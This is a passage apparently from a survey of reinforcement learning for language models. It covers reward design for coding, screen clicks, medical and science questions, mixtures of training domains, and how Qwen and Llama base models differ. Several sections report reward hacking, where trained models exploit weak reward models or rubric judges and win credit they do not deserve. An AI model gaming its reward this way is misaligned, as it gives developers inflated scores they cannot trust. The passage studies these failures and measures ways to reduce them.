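Mehta and colleagues, at the data company Surge AI, avoided much of this difficulty. In October 2026 they reported a run on Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, using the partial-credit reward described above and no SFT. Experts had written all 1,700 tasks from scratch. A thousand asked for changes to real repositories, and 700 asked for some result in a command-line environment. The training adjusted only a small set of added weights and passed over the tasks once. Scores from one attempt per task were:

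| Benchmark | Tasks | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

OpenAI recommends SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. The DeepSWE benchmark, which is unrelated to the model of the same name, appeared after Surge AI had collected its training tasks, as did SWE-Marathon and the two newest versions of Terminal-Bench. The pooled improvement on these newer benchmarks is statistically significant (p = 0.004), with the two overlapping versions of Terminal-Bench counted once. Some individual gains are less certain. SWE-Marathon rose from one task to five, and the 4.7-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro is not significant on its own.

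This is better evidence of a general improvement than a higher score on SWE-bench Verified. Two of the benchmarks also used different agent software from that used in training, so the model had not merely learned the habits of one tool. But Surge AI sells training data of this kind and has an interest in the result. It also trained only one model with one reward, so the experiment cannot show whether partial credit, the penalty for breaking old features or the quality of the tasks mattered most.

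On DeepSWE, the untrained model's typical failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, and 84% of failed attempts broke nothing that had worked before. In one task with 20 requirements, the model built nearly everything but defined two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. After training, it passed all 137. On the tasks it solved only after training, the model more often tested the requirements as written, whereas before training it had tested only the cases its code already handled. The median number of steps on DeepSWE also fell from 150 to 98.

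Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model mostly had the necessary knowledge and learned to finish the work. They chose their examples from tasks where training had succeeded, so the examples cannot show how common each change was. However, an earlier experiment by the same group also supports their conclusion. Training a model on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised its score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%.

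## Training reports on images, screens, science and open-ended answers

Training a model to repair software usually means running a project's tests for every rollout. Questions about images, screens and multiple-choice science take much less computation to score, because a program only has to compare a box, a point or a letter with a stored reference. The comparison becomes less reliable as answers get longer and more varied, and no fixed rule can grade medical advice or an explanation of a research field. Developers use another model to judge such answers, and reward hacking becomes a risk again.

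### Boxes and clicks

To locate an object in an image, a model writes the coordinates of a rectangle around it. Researchers usually reward the overlap between this box $B$ and a reference box $B^*$, a measure known as intersection over union:

$$R_{\text{IoU}} = \frac{\text{area}(B \cap B^*)}{\text{area}(B \cup B^*)}.$$

The reward is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't overlap, with partial credit in between.

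A model that operates a phone has to click in the right place, and the exact outline of the button matters less. Lu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *UI-R1*, therefore rewarded the click itself. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that accepts images as well as text, to follow one-step instructions on screenshots. Their reward is

$$R = R_{\text{type}} + R_{\text{click}} + R_{\text{format}}.$$

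Each term is 1 or 0. The first is 1 if the model chose the right action out of five (click, scroll, go back, open an app or enter text), the second is 1 if its click falls inside the reference box, and the third is 1 if the reply follows the required format.

Suppose a button is 100 pixels wide and 40 high, and the model draws a box of the same size 40 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 2,400 square pixels out of a combined 5,600, so the overlap is 0.43. A click at the centre of the model's box would still hit the button and earn full credit. Lu and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for an overlap above one half and 0 otherwise, which would give this box 0. The model trained with that reward located elements less accurately than the one trained with the click reward.

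The answer format has no field for the text to enter or the phone app to open, so a model that correctly chooses "enter text" is rewarded without having to work out what to type.

### UI-R1's results

The training set had only 136 tasks, all on phones, and 101 of them were clicks. Lu and colleagues selected tasks that the starting model got wrong. With 8 rollouts per task and 8 passes over the data, the run used about 8,700 rollouts and took eight hours on eight consumer graphics cards.

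The main test, ScreenSpot, measures how well a model finds elements on phones, websites and desktop computers. ScreenSpot-Pro does the same on high-resolution screens of professional software. The ScreenSpot column below averages the four published scores for websites and desktops. It leaves out phones because the training clicks came from the phone part of the benchmark.

| Model | Training tasks | ScreenSpot, web and desktop (%) | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) |
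|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 56.0 | 11.8 |
| After SFT | 500 | 68.2 | 10.8 |
| UI-R1-3B | 136 | 77.0 | 17.8 |
| UI-R1-E-3B, no written reasoning | about 2,000 | 87.5 | 33.5 |

Reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by 9 points on websites and desktops with about a quarter of the examples. Part of this lead may come from the choice of data. SFT used the whole phone set, while the researchers chose the 136 reinforcement learning tasks for difficulty and variety and found that this selection worked better than random tasks.

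UI-R1-E-3B writes no reasoning. Lu and colleagues first adjusted the reward to favour short correct answers, allowing more length on hard tasks, and then trained the model to answer directly. They conclude that simple tasks such as locating an element do not need reasoning. The increase from 17.8% to 33.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro overstates the benefit of dropping reasoning, because UI-R1-E-3B also had about fifteen times as many training tasks as the model that scored 17.8%. Another version that still reasoned at length, apparently trained on the larger set, scored 29.8%, while one trained without reasoning from the start scored 32.1%, a difference of 2.3 points. On a revised version of ScreenSpot, the difference was 0.7 points.

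This is still good evidence that the reasoning was unnecessary, and it agrees with the results on single tool calls. But the starting model had scored about 6 points higher on ScreenSpot when it reasoned first, so training seems to have removed the need to reason. Lu and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would also be unnecessary for tasks that require a plan over several screens.

### Science and medicine

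A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so it can be checked exactly, although lucky guesses also earn the reward. Projects differ in how much weight they give to format. DeepSeek weighted format and accuracy equally, while *InfiMed2* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes a ratio of 1 to 9.

A model may get a question about a medical image wrong because it cannot detect the relevant detail or because it cannot connect that detail to the right answer. *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) tested the two abilities separately in Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions made from twelve collections of medical images. On blood cells, the model scored 13%, about what guessing among the eight cell types would give, but a simple classifier trained on the output of its image encoder identified the cells 96% of the time. OctoMed, a related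 model with extensive medical SFT, had an equally good encoder by this measure and answered 76% of the questions correctly.

The researchers then applied a variant of GRPO to both models, using one task from each of three image types. Accuracy rose on the trained task and often on closely related tasks, such as those showing the same organs from another angle. It hardly changed on a different type of image, for example when they trained on organ scans and tested on tissue slides.

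In a final run, Jeddi and colleagues trained OctoMed on 8,000 questions balanced across image types. Its average over six medical benchmarks rose from 62.2% to 64.9%. The published percentages are consistent with tests of 170 to 200 questions each, so the gain would be about 30 more correct answers out of 1,170.

Logic puzzles are as easy to check as multiple-choice questions, and a program can generate them together with their answers. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used this approach to create 1,877 technical diagnosis tasks. The model reads the settings and logs of a failing AI training job, names the fault and corrects the settings, and a program gives partial credit. Before the main run, the researchers fixed their hypotheses and even the wording they would use for each possible result. Average rewards for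 Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct were:

| Training | Hard tasks | New variants of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT on 1,200 correct answers | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

SFT accounted for nearly all the improvement. GRPO after SFT had no detectable effect on the hard tasks and added about a third of a point on the new variants. Sagtani and Garg suggest that the errors left after SFT were too consistent for GRPO, which learns from differences in score within a group of answers. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the SFT model had not mastered, its three test answers all earned the same score.

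The set-up favoured SFT because its training examples were perfect answers from the program that wrote the tasks. The reinforcement learning run was also short, at 60 steps, or about 7,700 rollouts. But UI-R1 gained 21 points on websites and desktops with a similar number of rollouts, so the short run probably doesn't fully explain the result.

Reinforcement learning after SFT can also raise a model's overall score while lowering its score on high-risk cases. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a model that handles requests for prescription refills. SFT taught it to ask more questions, which raised its high-risk score from 0.151 to 0.195 but lowered its overall score, because it also asked patients with routine requests too many questions. GRPO then raised the overall score from 0.318 to 0.431 by making the model ask fewer questions, but the high-risk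 score fell to 0.032, far below the untrained model's 0.151.

### Mixing fields

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on a mix of four fields, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports no run with one field left out, so it cannot show which fields helped the others.

*NEMOTRON-CROSSTHINK* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) varied the mixture of training questions. The team collected about 589,000 questions, two-thirds on general subjects such as science, law and economics and the rest on mathematics. About three-quarters of the general questions were multiple-choice. An answer earned a reward only if both its result and its format were correct. The team discarded open-ended general questions with reference answers longer than ten words to keep exact matching workable.

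The main runs applied GRPO to the base model Qwen2.5-7B. The averages below cover five general tests and two mathematics tests:

| Training data | General tests (%) | Mathematics tests (%) | All seven (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 44.2 | 44.8 |
| General questions only | 49.2 | 63.6 | 53.3 |
| Mathematics only | 51.2 | 74.3 | 57.8 |
| All sources in proportion to their size | 50.5 | 68.5 | 55.7 |
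| General and mathematics, weighted 2:1 | 52.8 | 71.3 | 58.1 |

Training on one field raised scores in others. Training on mathematics alone raised scores on the general tests by 6 points, more than training on the general questions did. Training on the general questions alone raised scores on the mathematics tests by 19 points. Some of these gains probably came from learning the answer format, because in every run a base model was taught to put its final answer in a box. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and one of the five general tests, stayed within 1.5 points of its starting value in all four runs.

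Akter and colleagues also conclude that mathematics alone is not enough, because the 2:1 mixture scored 1.6 points higher than mathematics alone on the general tests. Over all seven tests, the lead is only 0.3 points. Even the 1.6 points could be chance, because the last two rows of the table describe almost the same mixture, yet their scores differ by 2.3 points on the general tests and 2.5 overall. The mixtures are so similar because the collection is already two-thirds general questions, and no source's share differs by more than 0.4 percentage points between them.

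A second experiment makes the benefit of mixing somewhat more credible. In a shorter run on Nemotron-H, an 8B model with a different architecture, the 2:1 mixture beat training on mathematics alone by 1.9 points on the general tests but scored about 4 points lower on mathematics.

Training on a narrow source can damage other abilities. After 250 steps of training only on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, a model's score on a mathematics test fell from 48.3% to 22.0%. After 250 steps of training only on synthetic mathematics problems, another model's MMLU score fell from 74.2% to 54.0%. These models may have learned to answer every question in the style of their training data, such as with a letter, but the paper does not test this.

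Akter and colleagues report two further improvements. Removing the options from multiple-choice questions, so that guesses are rarely correct, raised the seven-test average from 55.7% to 56.9%. For a 32B model, dropping general questions that the 7B model could already answer raised the average from 65.8% to 68.0%. Both gains are smaller than the difference between the two nearly identical mixtures, and half of the second comes from solving three more problems on a 40-problem contest. Scores on multiple-choice tests also depend on how the scoring program extracts the letter, which re-scoring studies examine.

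### Answers that no exact match can grade

A fixed rule can still score some free-text answers. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) describes a program that finds the medical concepts in an answer, looks them up in a standard vocabulary and measures their overlap with those in the reference answer. Two names for the same drug therefore match. With a reward built partly on this overlap, the small model Phi-3-mini reached 70.0% exact-match accuracy on medical exam questions, compared with 68.0% after SFT. However, concept overlap is a crude measure of meaning, because "give aspirin" and "do not give aspirin" mention the same drug.

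Developers can instead have a language model judge whether an answer means the same as the reference. In *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025), the model being trained writes a ranked list of possible answers, and a judge model checks whether any of them matches the reference in meaning. A match in first place receives a reward of 1, in second place 1/2 and in third place 1/3. The judge can accept "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction", which exact matching would reject.

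For the many requests that have no single right answer, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, with the two responses in random order. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones.

These precautions did not prevent the reward hacking in DeepSeek's Codeforces example, where the reward kept rising as contest results got worse. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to systematic errors in the reward model, which training exploited. A rising reward means that more answers are correct when it comes from a reliable rule, but with a trained reward model it may only mean that the answers exploit the model's errors better. The reward curve looks the same in both cases. DeepSeek detected the problem because it was also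 measuring contest programming.

The run shows that optimizing for the reward model damaged coding ability, as measured by Codeforces. Codeforces does not measure helpfulness, so the result does not show that the answers became less helpful. Showing that would require a second, better judge of the same responses, which later studies used.

Despite these problems, *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, describes a trade-off between trained reward models and rules. A trained reward model can score many kinds of task, while rules are simpler and usually more stable but have to be designed for each task.

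### Scoring against written criteria

A newer approach breaks the judgment into smaller questions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually from a reference answer. A judge model decides whether a response meets each criterion. If $c_j$ is 1 for a criterion met and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is its weight, the reward is

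$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a common mistake 0.9. A response that meets one essential and one important criterion but makes the mistake named in a third earns (1.0 + 0.7)/(1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9), or about 0.65. In a variant that worked better overall, the judge reads all the criteria and then gives one score from 1 to 10.

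The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others. The criteria-based runs in this comparison used the single-score variant:

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9 |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
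| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Criteria that people wrote | 34.8 |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 8 points, and turning the reference into criteria added another 4. However, Gunjal and colleagues used the same small judge, GPT-4o-mini, in training and in their main evaluations, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would also have scored well.

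A year later, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, checked for this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then graded the same responses against the same criteria. At each checkpoint, the researchers counted how many of the model's newly credited criteria all three graders rejected.

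With the weak judge, the share of new credit that was undeserved rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The most common error was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the response met only one part. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

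A better judge solved only part of the problem. When the three graders compared responses using the criteria, they preferred the model trained with the strong judge to its starting model on 86% of medical prompts, but without the criteria they preferred the starting model on 78%. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

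Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the criteria. About 90% of the weight rewards a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false.

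All the graders are language models. They agree with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but the study does not compare their overall preferences with those of experts, and these preferences could partly reflect a bias toward short answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a test set-up that depends less on having a better judge. It plants known biases in the training judge and studies how they lead to reward hacking.

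Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with newer models and tried to reduce it. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade test responses every 20 steps. On difficult HealthBench questions, the score given by Claude peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the score given by GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score given by Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

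Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for every response in a group, so that no single trick always raises the score. Dropping half the criteria raised the average science score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, and the medical score from 28.2% to 30.1%. Even with this change, the science score fell 16 points from its peak. The peak scores barely changed on medical questions (31.2% and 31.5%) and rose by about 2 points on science, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would gain little from the method. Finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs about twenty times as much and is too expensive to use on every rollout.

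Other methods change the criteria during training. *RARE* (2026) explains that fixed criteria can stop separating good responses from bad ones as the model's output changes, and describes methods that rewrite the criteria based on differences among the model's recent responses. The reward then stays informative for longer, but because the criteria keep changing, a rise in the training score is even harder to interpret without an independent test.

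## Experiments that change the starting model

Most of the training reports above start from Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, but model families can respond differently to the same training. In *ToolRL*, reinforcement learning beat SFT by 22 points on a Qwen model but only tied with it on Llama, Meta's open family. In later experiments, some Qwen models improved even with random rewards. If a family improves under almost any training, testing only that family cannot show whether a particular reward or dataset caused the gain.

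Comparing two rewards on the same Qwen model avoids part of this problem, because whatever the model would have gained anyway appears on both sides. It still leaves open whether the better reward would also win on another family. The main reports used these starting models:

| Project | Qwen models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| ToolRL | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 1.5B to 7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
| Tool-N1 | Qwen2.5-Instruct, mainly 7B and 14B | Llama 3 and 3.1, 8B |
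| Search-R1 | Qwen2.5 base and instruct, 3B to 14B | – |
| ReTool | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | – |
| ToRL | Qwen2.5-Math base, 1.5B and 7B | – |
| R1-Code-Interpreter | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 3B to 14B | – |
| DeepCoder | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | – |
| SWE-RL | – | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
| Surge AI's coding run | – | Kimi K2.7 Code |
| UI-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | – |
| NEMOTRON-CROSSTHINK | Qwen2.5 base, 7B and 32B | Nemotron-H, 8B |
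| Rubrics as Rewards | Qwen2.5-7B | – |

Ten of the twelve projects trained Qwen models, and seven of those trained only Qwen models. AM and Light-R1, two projects that tried to reproduce the reasoning of R1's distilled models, also started from Qwen2.5, according to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* by Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025). Newer projects often use newer Qwen models. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) starts from Qwen3-8B-Base, and *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Jayadas and colleagues acknowledge that their search results come from a single model, Qwen3.5-0.8B.

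### What Qwen models do before training

A base model should need a prompt template before it reliably answers questions. When Liu and colleagues tested templates, the Qwen2.5 base models answered every question without one, and adding a template made the mathematics versions less accurate. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, before any reinforcement learning, was:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) |
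|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1-Zero's template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

Alibaba included question–answer pairs from a chat model in the pretraining data for Qwen2.5-Math. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on each question joined directly to its answer, which would already make it resemble a fine-tuned model.

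The measured gain from training therefore depends heavily on the prompt. The researchers trained the 1.5B model with R1-Zero's template, with Qwen's template and with no template. When the training questions were suitable, all three versions ended near 40%. The gain was about 32 points with R1-Zero's template but only about 7 with no template. The gain was larger with R1-Zero's template because that template had suppressed an ability the model already had, and training restored it.

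With Qwen's own template, the best training set was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Training on it nearly doubled accuracy on the much harder test questions. Grade-school arithmetic is unlikely to have taught the model competition mathematics, so the training seems to have elicited ability the model already had.

### DeepSeek's small models

DeepSeek's own experience suggested that model size was decisive. Early in the project, it tried reinforcement learning on a 7B model and on a 16B mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and their answers grew longer but became repetitive. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve, and DeepSeek recommends large models for this kind of training.

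Another experiment in the same paper shows that model size was not the whole explanation. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B for about 10,000 updates and reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's instruct version. A 7B model can therefore do well on AIME after reinforcement learning if its pretraining has prepared it for mathematics. The paper gives no score for the base model, so it is unknown how much the training helped.

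DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math because Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model. Its pretraining data could not have included o1's outputs or imitations of them, so the experiment rules out prior exposure to such text. It does not rule out exposure to ordinary worked solutions, which the data could have included in large numbers.

R1-Zero's base model was less protected from existing reasoning text. DeepSeek acknowledges that the model had seen many reasoning traces in pretraining, as well as some answers written by OpenAI's models. When Liu and colleagues gave the base model 500 mathematics questions, some of its responses contained phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero wrote such phrases more often, but the base model could produce them before reinforcement learning.

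Models of the same size can also be pretrained on very different amounts of text. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) lists about 36 trillion pretraining tokens for Qwen 3 8B and 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 8B.

### One recipe on ten base models

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, applying GRPO to ten base models. Each model trained on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise, and no format reward. The training settings were the same throughout, but the team gave four of the weaker models a simpler prompt and matched the difficulty of the problems to the model.

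The table shows scores before and after training, in percent. The first column of scores gives the average over six mathematics tests, and the AIME column gives the average over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Base model | Six-test average | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.3 → 18.6 | 21.2 → 75.0 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 → 22.0 | 39.7 → 79.2 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 → 29.2 | 28.4 → 78.5 | 0.0 → 0.6 |
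| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 → 49.6 | 78.6 → 92.0 | 0.5 → 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1 → 20.9 | 36.7 → 49.5 | 0.3 → 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5 → 36.1 | 55.7 → 74.4 | 0.1 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | 88.2 → 91.7 | 0.3 → 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 → 59.5 | 65.5 → 90.2 | 8.6 → 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.2 → 56.8 | 91.6 → 94.4 | 3.4 → 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 → 61.9 | 92.9 → 95.9 | 4.5 → 27.2 |

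Every model improved, and the six-test average rose by about 16 points for Qwen and non-Qwen models alike, so the recipe is clearly not limited to Qwen. But the weaker models gained mostly on easy questions. GSM8K alone accounts for over half of Llama's average gain and two-thirds of Mistral-7B's, while neither made any real progress on AIME.

This may explain DeepSeek's early failures, since it tested mainly on AIME at the time. Training nearly tripled DeepSeek-Math-7B's GSM8K score, but a team that looked only at AIME would have concluded that the training did nothing.

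The table also helps to separate the effect of size from that of pretraining. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did almost as well on AIME as the 32B general model and much better than the 14B one. It started 8.3 points above the general 7B model and finished 8.4 points above it. Its specialized pretraining raised its starting score, and reinforcement learning added about the same amount to both 7B models.

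Some of the gains outside Qwen are smaller than they look. Before reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.7% on GSM8K in Zeng and colleagues' study but 55.1% in *OctoThinker*, a later project that put eight worked examples in the prompt. Measured from the higher score, Llama's gain falls from about 40 points to 24. Zeng and colleagues also report gains on general-knowledge tests, but *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) found no gain for some of the same models in newly generated answers.

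The best training data depended on the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B did best when trained on the hardest of three problem sets and worst when trained on the easiest. Mistral-7B did worst with the hardest set, because it rarely produced a correct answer to learn from, and its training collapsed into long, useless output.

The effect of a strict format reward also depended on the starting model. Answers outside the required box received a penalty of −1. Llama-3.1-8B rarely followed this format, so the penalty discouraged many correct solutions and the model collapsed early in training. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start and got worse only later.

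Zeng and colleagues also changed a starting model themselves, fine-tuning Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short worked solutions before reinforcement learning. This raised its initial accuracy but lowered its final accuracy, and 500 steps of fine-tuning lowered the final accuracy more than 100 did. In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, by contrast, reinforcement learning barely worked without SFT first. The SFT examples showed the model how to work with an interpreter over several turns, which it could not do well at first, whereas Mistral could already write short solutions.

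### Habits that Llama lacked

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) looked for a more specific difference between Qwen and Llama. They trained the base models Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, the number puzzle from Xu and Wang's calculator experiment. For example, one can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of PPO with the same settings, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

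The researchers used another model to count four habits in the answers: checking a result, abandoning a failed approach (backtracking), setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama and even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed them, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now did as well as Qwen. In two controls, the solutions contained either no reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length, and Llama reached only 30 to 35%. Fine-tuning only on solutions that displayed the habits but ended in a wrong answer worked as well as using correct solutions, so Llama had learned a way of searching rather than the answers to particular puzzles.

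In another, less targeted experiment, Llama continued pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text. One set came from documents that showed the habits, and a control set came from documents that mostly lacked them. Qwen2.5-32B rewrote both sets in the same question-and-answer layout. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen if it had trained on the first set, but improved little if it had trained on the control set. Because the two sets shared a layout, format is unlikely to explain the difference.

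This is strong causal evidence, but only for two small models on one puzzle. Countdown suits trial and error unusually well because a player can check each attempt with simple arithmetic. Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful habits to differ in other tasks, such as coding.

The habits may not need to be common at the start either. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, the frequency of checking and backtracking in Mistral-Small-24B's answers rose from almost 0% to about 50% without special preparation. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a rare habit if it appears in some successful answers, and a 24B model may produce such answers more often than a 3B one.

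### More mathematics for Llama

On broader mathematics, Llama needed much more preparation. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 8,000 competition problems. Qwen improved steadily, while Llama gained little and got worse on GSM8K. Llama began to write its boxed answer first and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

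They then gave Llama extra pretraining before reinforcement learning, a step known as mid-training. Reinforcement learning worked much better after mid-training on 20 billion tokens from MegaMath-Web-Pro, a carefully filtered collection of mathematical web pages. The same amount of another collection, FineMath-4plus, helped only slightly, and the repetitive answers remained. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, however, reinforcement learning barely improved the original Llama-3.2-3B but clearly improved a version with further pretraining on FineMath. They used R1-Zero's template and their own Dr. GRPO, which may partly explain why FineMath helped more in their experiment.

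Versions of Llama mid-trained on 70 billion and 100 billion extra tokens scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token version did better afterwards. A base model's benchmark score therefore doesn't fully predict how well it will respond to reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues trained the final models on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then on 20 billion that included questions with worked answers. This raised the 3B model's average on four main tests from 10.6% to 23.5% before any reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model's curves roughly matched those of Qwen2.5-3B.

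In that version, 30% of the final mixture was long reasoning distilled from DeepSeek models, so part of its success may come from imitation. But a version with only short worked solutions finished slightly behind, mainly on hard tests, so most of the catching up apparently did not depend on DeepSeek's reasoning.

The preparation took over 25,000 times as many tokens as Gandhi and colleagues' pretraining experiment. Adding a search habit for a number puzzle seems to take far less training data than building broad mathematical skill.

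### Distillation against reinforcement learning

Distillation changes a starting model more directly. To compare distillation with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on the 800,000 examples from R1's third training stage and trained another with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science.

| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning (%) | Distillation (%) |
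|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation scored higher on every test, by almost 26 points on AIME. ByteDance later reached 50% on AIME with the same base model and its improved version of GRPO, so the improvement closed only a small part of the gap.

The result shows that a 32B model can use reasoning that it would struggle to discover from its own attempts. It does not make reinforcement learning unnecessary, since R1 itself learned to reason partly through it. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is the more efficient choice for small models, but advancing beyond the strongest existing models may still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

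Distillation also nearly removed the difference between the Llama and Qwen families. The distilled 8B Llama scored 50.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.5% for the distilled 7B Qwen. They were almost level on GPQA Diamond (49.0% and 49.1%), and Llama was ahead on LiveCodeBench (39.6% and 37.6%). In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Llama-3.1-8B had remained at 0.2% on AIME after reinforcement learning. Llama models of this size can evidently solve such problems, but with that training recipe the model produced almost no successful attempts to learn from.

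### The same comparison outside mathematics

Experiments on other tasks suggest that Qwen's advantage is specific to certain skills. Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the same 500-step GRPO recipe on five kinds of generated puzzles. Success rates on 100 new puzzles of each kind, averaged over three runs, were:

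| Task | Qwen before (%) | Qwen after (%) | Llama before (%) | Llama after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the rule that changes a row of numbers | 4.7 | 26.0 | 2.3 | 17.0 |
| Rotate, flip or cut a grid of numbers | 1.3 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Reach 24 from four numbers | 4.3 | 48.0 | 2.7 | 20.7 |
| Spell a word backwards | 4.3 | 51.0 | 20.0 | 95.7 |
| Sort words alphabetically | 1.3 | 53.3 | 8.7 | 80.0 |

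Qwen finished ahead on the three number tasks and Llama on the two word tasks. The "24 game" is close to Countdown, and Qwen's lead there resembles the one Gandhi and colleagues found. Across all five tasks, Llama gained slightly more, averaging 37 points against Qwen's 34. Testing only spelling and sorting would have made Llama look like the easier family to train.

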